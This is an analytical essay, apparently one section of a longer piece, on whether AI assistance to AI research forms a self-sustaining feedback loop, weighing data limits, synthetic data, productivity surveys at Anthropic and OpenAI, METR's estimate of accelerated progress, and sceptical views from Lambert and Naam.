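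In a more practical test, Kim and colleagues gave an existing model with 3 billion parameters further training in maths. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on three maths tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion tokens, which they report as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. However, the 73-billion-token run used the original settings. On 4 billion tokens, the team gained 10 points over those settings, nearly 4 of them from training in smaller batches. With equally good settings, the 73-billion-token run might have scored higher than the ensemble.

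### Better text or better use of text

Cunningham and colleagues contrast two views of past progress that bear on how much fixed data would slow the leading companies. Millidge credits much of that progress to better data and is among those who think a shortage of good data could hold AI back. Ho and colleagues concluded in 2024 that most algorithmic progress was "data-augmenting", meaning that it had the same effect as having more text. If so, better algorithms might keep having that effect when the supply of text stops growing.

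Ho and colleagues' evidence can't show which of these views is right, because their equation counts tokens without measuring their quality. If a developer replaced a billion tokens of junk with a billion tokens of good prose and got a better model, the equation would attribute the improvement to time, as though the developer had found a method that learns more from each token. Patel and Han's small experiments, which separated better data from better algorithms, favour Millidge's view.

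A developer can improve a fixed collection of text by filtering out bad pages or changing the order and proportions of the rest, and automated researchers could look for better ways to do this. When text is scarce, though, filtering means more repetition. A developer who keeps only the best tenth of a trillion tokens has 100 billion left, and has to repeat them ten times as often to train for equally long. Other gains in data quality come from paying people to write new examples. Epoch AI cites Surge AI, a supplier of training data with more than $1 billion in revenue. Those gains would stop if data were fixed.

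Keeping data fixed would probably remove some, but not all, of the largest past sources of progress. How much this mattered would depend on whether developers could use compute to make new data.

### Turning compute into data

Developers can make new data by having a model rewrite existing documents, for instance as questions and answers. Qin and colleagues compared this with repeating the original documents and estimated the maximum benefit of each. The table gives the limits implied by their fitted formula for a developer who starts with 20 tokens per parameter. A value of 5 means that unlimited repetition would be as good as having five times as much original text.

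| Model size | Unlimited repetition | Unlimited paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 9 times | 8 times |
| 600 million | 5 times | 1.7 times |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 2.5 times | 1.03 times |

If the extrapolation holds, paraphrases barely help large models. The test favored paraphrases, because the model that wrote them had trained on far more text than the experiment allowed. But that model had only 1.7 billion parameters, and a better model might write more useful text. The formula also describes ordinary training of a single model, so it leaves out the gains from ensembles.

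Other kinds of model-written text may provide benefits that ensembles don't. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that some of them lowered the estimated limit for ensembles by at least a further 0.12. Text that a model wrote freely to train another model of the same kind did not, possibly because training on it works like averaging two models, and an ensemble already provides that benefit.

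A program can also generate unlimited data from simple rules, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. Earlier researchers reported that models learned language better after first training on such data. Stern and colleagues reproduced one of these gains, a 5.4% improvement, but it disappeared when they chose better starting values for the parameters. With 100 million tokens of real text and a fixed amount of compute, repeating the text worked better than every kind of rule-generated data they tried. The artificial data helped when they added it without reducing the training on real text, but not once they had a billion real tokens. They tested it mainly as a separate first stage, and models forgot much of what they had learned in that stage once training on real text began.

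Reasoning models also learn by attempting tasks that a program can check automatically, so they can discover solutions that no human text contains. Generating millions of attempts requires only compute, but each attempt may be thousands of tokens long and be graded only as right or wrong.

The tasks must also suit the model's ability. Suppose a developer allows 16 attempts at each task, and training can use only tasks with both successes and failures. If the model succeeds half the time, nearly every task is useful. If it succeeds or fails only once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 2% are. As the model improves, it needs harder tasks, and somebody has to write them along with reliable ways of checking the answers. Epoch AI notes that leading companies already spend part of their data budgets on environments for this kind of training. If models could write good tasks themselves, the supply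 of tasks would depend much less on people.

Much valuable work can't be checked automatically, and skill learned on checkable tasks may not carry over to it. For instance, AI models recently improved sharply at mathematics but did not clearly improve at judging research proposals in *TASTE*. We would expect this difference if skills transferred poorly, but nobody has shown that it comes from training on checkable tasks.

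Research on algorithms lies between these cases. A program can score a new training method by the loss it achieves, so AI researchers could learn from their own experiments without more human text, but each attempt would require a training run. A company that made up for missing data this way would need more experimental compute, which is also scarce when the number of chips is fixed.

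## Is the feedback from AI into AI research strong enough to sustain itself today?

At the leading AI companies in late 2026, people still come up with most of the main research ideas, while AI agents write much of the code and run many of the experiments. Even without full automation, progress could already be sustaining itself if each new model helps researchers enough to bring the next one sooner. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much help that would take, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much help their researchers get.

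### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues treat AI development as a set of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Suppose, in an invented example, that 1% more algorithmic efficiency makes models 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

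Efficiency also affects discovery directly, because past discoveries change how hard the next ones are. In the Jones equation this direct loop has a strength of 1 − β, where β is idea difficulty, so if β is 0.5, the loop's strength is also 0.5. Progress sustains its own acceleration when the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. Together the two loops come to 0.9, so if efficiency is 1% higher, its monthly gain is only 0.9% higher, and its percentage growth slows down unless somebody adds people or chips. If better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, and this adds a loop with a strength of 0.2, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up on its own.

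### Fifteen percent per point

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors:

r × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1

If AI did all the research and each doubling of efficiency doubled the AI workforce, the last two factors would multiply to 1, and the condition would again be r > 1. While AI only assists, those two factors depend on how much a better model helps.

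Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount. They put r at about 1, which means that research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep progress steady. A gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, which is a continuous rate of about 15% per point.

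They estimate the actual gain starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold.

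The 9% is the least reliable number in the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on how capability affects research effort, and they think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Staff gave that estimate for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, not for Opus 4.8. It also describes people's work, whereas research effort includes compute.

The value of r is also uncertain, because it depends on the assumption that efficiency grows threefold a year. The table shows how the comparison changes with other assumptions.

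| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows twofold a year | 24% | 9% |
| Labour has only half the weight in research effort | 15% | 4% |

Ho's best guess is tenfold, and at that value the feedback would already be strong enough if staff really are four times as productive. The remaining factor, the effect of efficiency on capability, is better measured. But if new methods help mainly in larger training runs, as the transformer did, a company with a fixed stock of chips would gain fewer points than this calculation assumes.

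Cunningham and colleagues also describe another way to estimate the gain per point. Older studies imply that one ECI point is worth as much as running 15–30% more copies of an AI researcher. How much those copies add to research depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. For a gain of 15% per point, that share would have to be at least half if a point is worth 30% more copies, and all of it if a point is worth 15% more. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this share.

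A recent rise may also not show up in an average over 16 points. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, each of those four points was worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose".

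### What the companies count

In spring 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa lists possible reasons. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function, and some of the code may do low-stakes jobs nobody would have bothered with before. If the code is as good as it used to be, Kwa calculates that researchers are more than twice as productive. He guesses that research as a whole will go twice as fast only when researchers are about 3.5 times as productive, because AI doesn't give them more compute.

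The fourfold estimate comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a similar survey from the company's February risk report and found little useful evidence in it, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

Anthropic also tests each new model directly by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. As in the speedrun, the model has a clear score to improve, so the test shows little about its judgement.

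To test models' judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done next. Another model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. The best model five months earlier had scored 51%. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, the scores are evidence that models have improved, but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

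Anthropic has also charted Claude's role in the company's AI research tasks. According to Naam, Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of them but completes none entirely on its own. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a critic lists the share that Claude leads as 26%.

*Research acceleration*, OpenAI's November 2026 update to a September report, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they give to agents. The rate also varies with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

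Spider's Web's *Wyrabia trzy dniówki w osiem godzin* (2026), an account of the September report, reports that people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had much more compute by then.

The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day at list prices in mid-August, and $2,400 worth a day in October. The October rate comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. This suggests AI labour is becoming a substantial part of research spending, though running its own models may cost OpenAI much less than list prices.

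OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far below Anthropic's fourfold estimate. Both figures are guesses, but people may think harder about what they would give up than about how productive they feel.

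*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the same staff credited people with most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ones. So agents don't yet seem to add much to the ideas human researchers can find.

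### Anthropic's models improve twice as fast

These figures don't show how much faster the models themselves improve. METR tried to measure that at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It had access to scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and about 15 interviews with staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

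METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this speedup, which implies that software progress sped up more than total progress did. If half of the earlier progress came from compute, and compute kept growing at the same rate, software progress must have become 2.8 times as fast to make total progress 1.9 times as fast.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. In informal polls, staff said the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treats this as very weak evidence. METR also warns that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is.

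Outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster too.

OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. On its internal version of the ECI, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, although the two periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so either agents help Anthropic much more or part of Anthropic's acceleration has another cause. When Anthropic's scores jumped in spring 2026,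 Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company had been behind and was catching up, or had made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat. METR's data count against the second explanation for the longer period, but Anthropic may still have been catching up.

### Why a faster pace can still depend on people and chips

Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress. Suppose the three factors multiply to 0.5, and a company's growing staff and stock of chips would by themselves double efficiency once a year. The better models that result would help researchers add another half a doubling, the models from that progress would add a quarter, and so on. The total would level off at two doublings a year. If the company stopped adding people and chips, progress would gradually slow.

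Feedback with a strength of s eventually makes progress 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9% and 15% imply a strength of about 0.56, which would make algorithmic progress about 2.3 times as fast. So the pace METR found is roughly what we would expect from feedback well below the threshold. The pace would rise for a while before settling, and the rise would look much like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

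METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out, because training compute at Anthropic kept growing, though no faster than before. To show that progress sustains itself, someone would have to separate out the contribution of compute and staff, or show that progress keeps accelerating when both stop growing.

An acceleration can also end because AI improves only part of the process, as in Amdahl's law. If training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can make only one of them more efficient, it can save at most half of the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary accelerations because AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check, such as in running models more efficiently, and less with new model designs.

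They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could keep getting better at making training code efficient while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to check. An index of well-specified tasks would mostly measure the first kind of progress.

The index is also backward-looking because, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, a model's score reflects the research that went into building it, not what the model will contribute to the next one. Anthropic credited an earlier acceleration in its models' scores, around the time of Mythos Preview, to advances made by human researchers. If AI is responsible for most of the more recent acceleration, as METR believes, AI's contribution has grown quickly.

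METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. But if METR is right, and each new model takes over more of the research, feedback that is now too weak to sustain itself could become strong enough.

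### How far short?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, expects friction to keep the feedback weak. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he accepts that AI will become central to building better AI, but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, but the best researchers make many changes work together, which Lambert thinks is a very different skill. He says over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

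Lambert also cites the "complexity brake" described by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, which is much the same as ideas getting harder to find. The brake lowers r in the condition above, while Lambert's point about agents concerns how much capability adds to research effort. Neither point alone shows that the product is below 1. METR's results don't fit a straight line well so far, but they come from the kind of measurable task on which Lambert expects agents to succeed.

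In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Naam estimates that the feedback would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that doubling it would be more than enough. Much of this difference could come from different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers. If agents make people 1.7 times as productive, as the answers from OpenAI's staff suggest, and this gain is spread over the same 16 ECI points, each point raises productivity by about 3%. The feedback would then need to be about five times as strong, or about ten times if labour had only half the weight in research effort.

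Naam also argues that benchmarks make AI look more independent than it is. In OpenAI's September data, agents completed 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Mythos Preview had achieved the same 80% success rate on METR coding tasks of about three hours. The two sets of tasks differ, but a gap this large suggests that real research is much harder to automate than benchmark tasks.

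However, the 15-minute limit may understate how useful AI is as an assistant, because it depends heavily on the required success rate. By October, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, and a researcher who can quickly spot a failure may save a lot of time even when half the attempts fail. Naam's figure also covers only the first seven months of the year, so it misses some of the rise in success rates that OpenAI reported in November. His evidence is therefore stronger against AI soon doing research alone than against strong feedback from AI that assists researchers.

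Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These misses are a good reason to doubt that the gain per ECI point will stay at its past average. But we can't infer from them whether the gain will reach 15%, because the forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, and feedback at about half the required strength is enough to double that pace.
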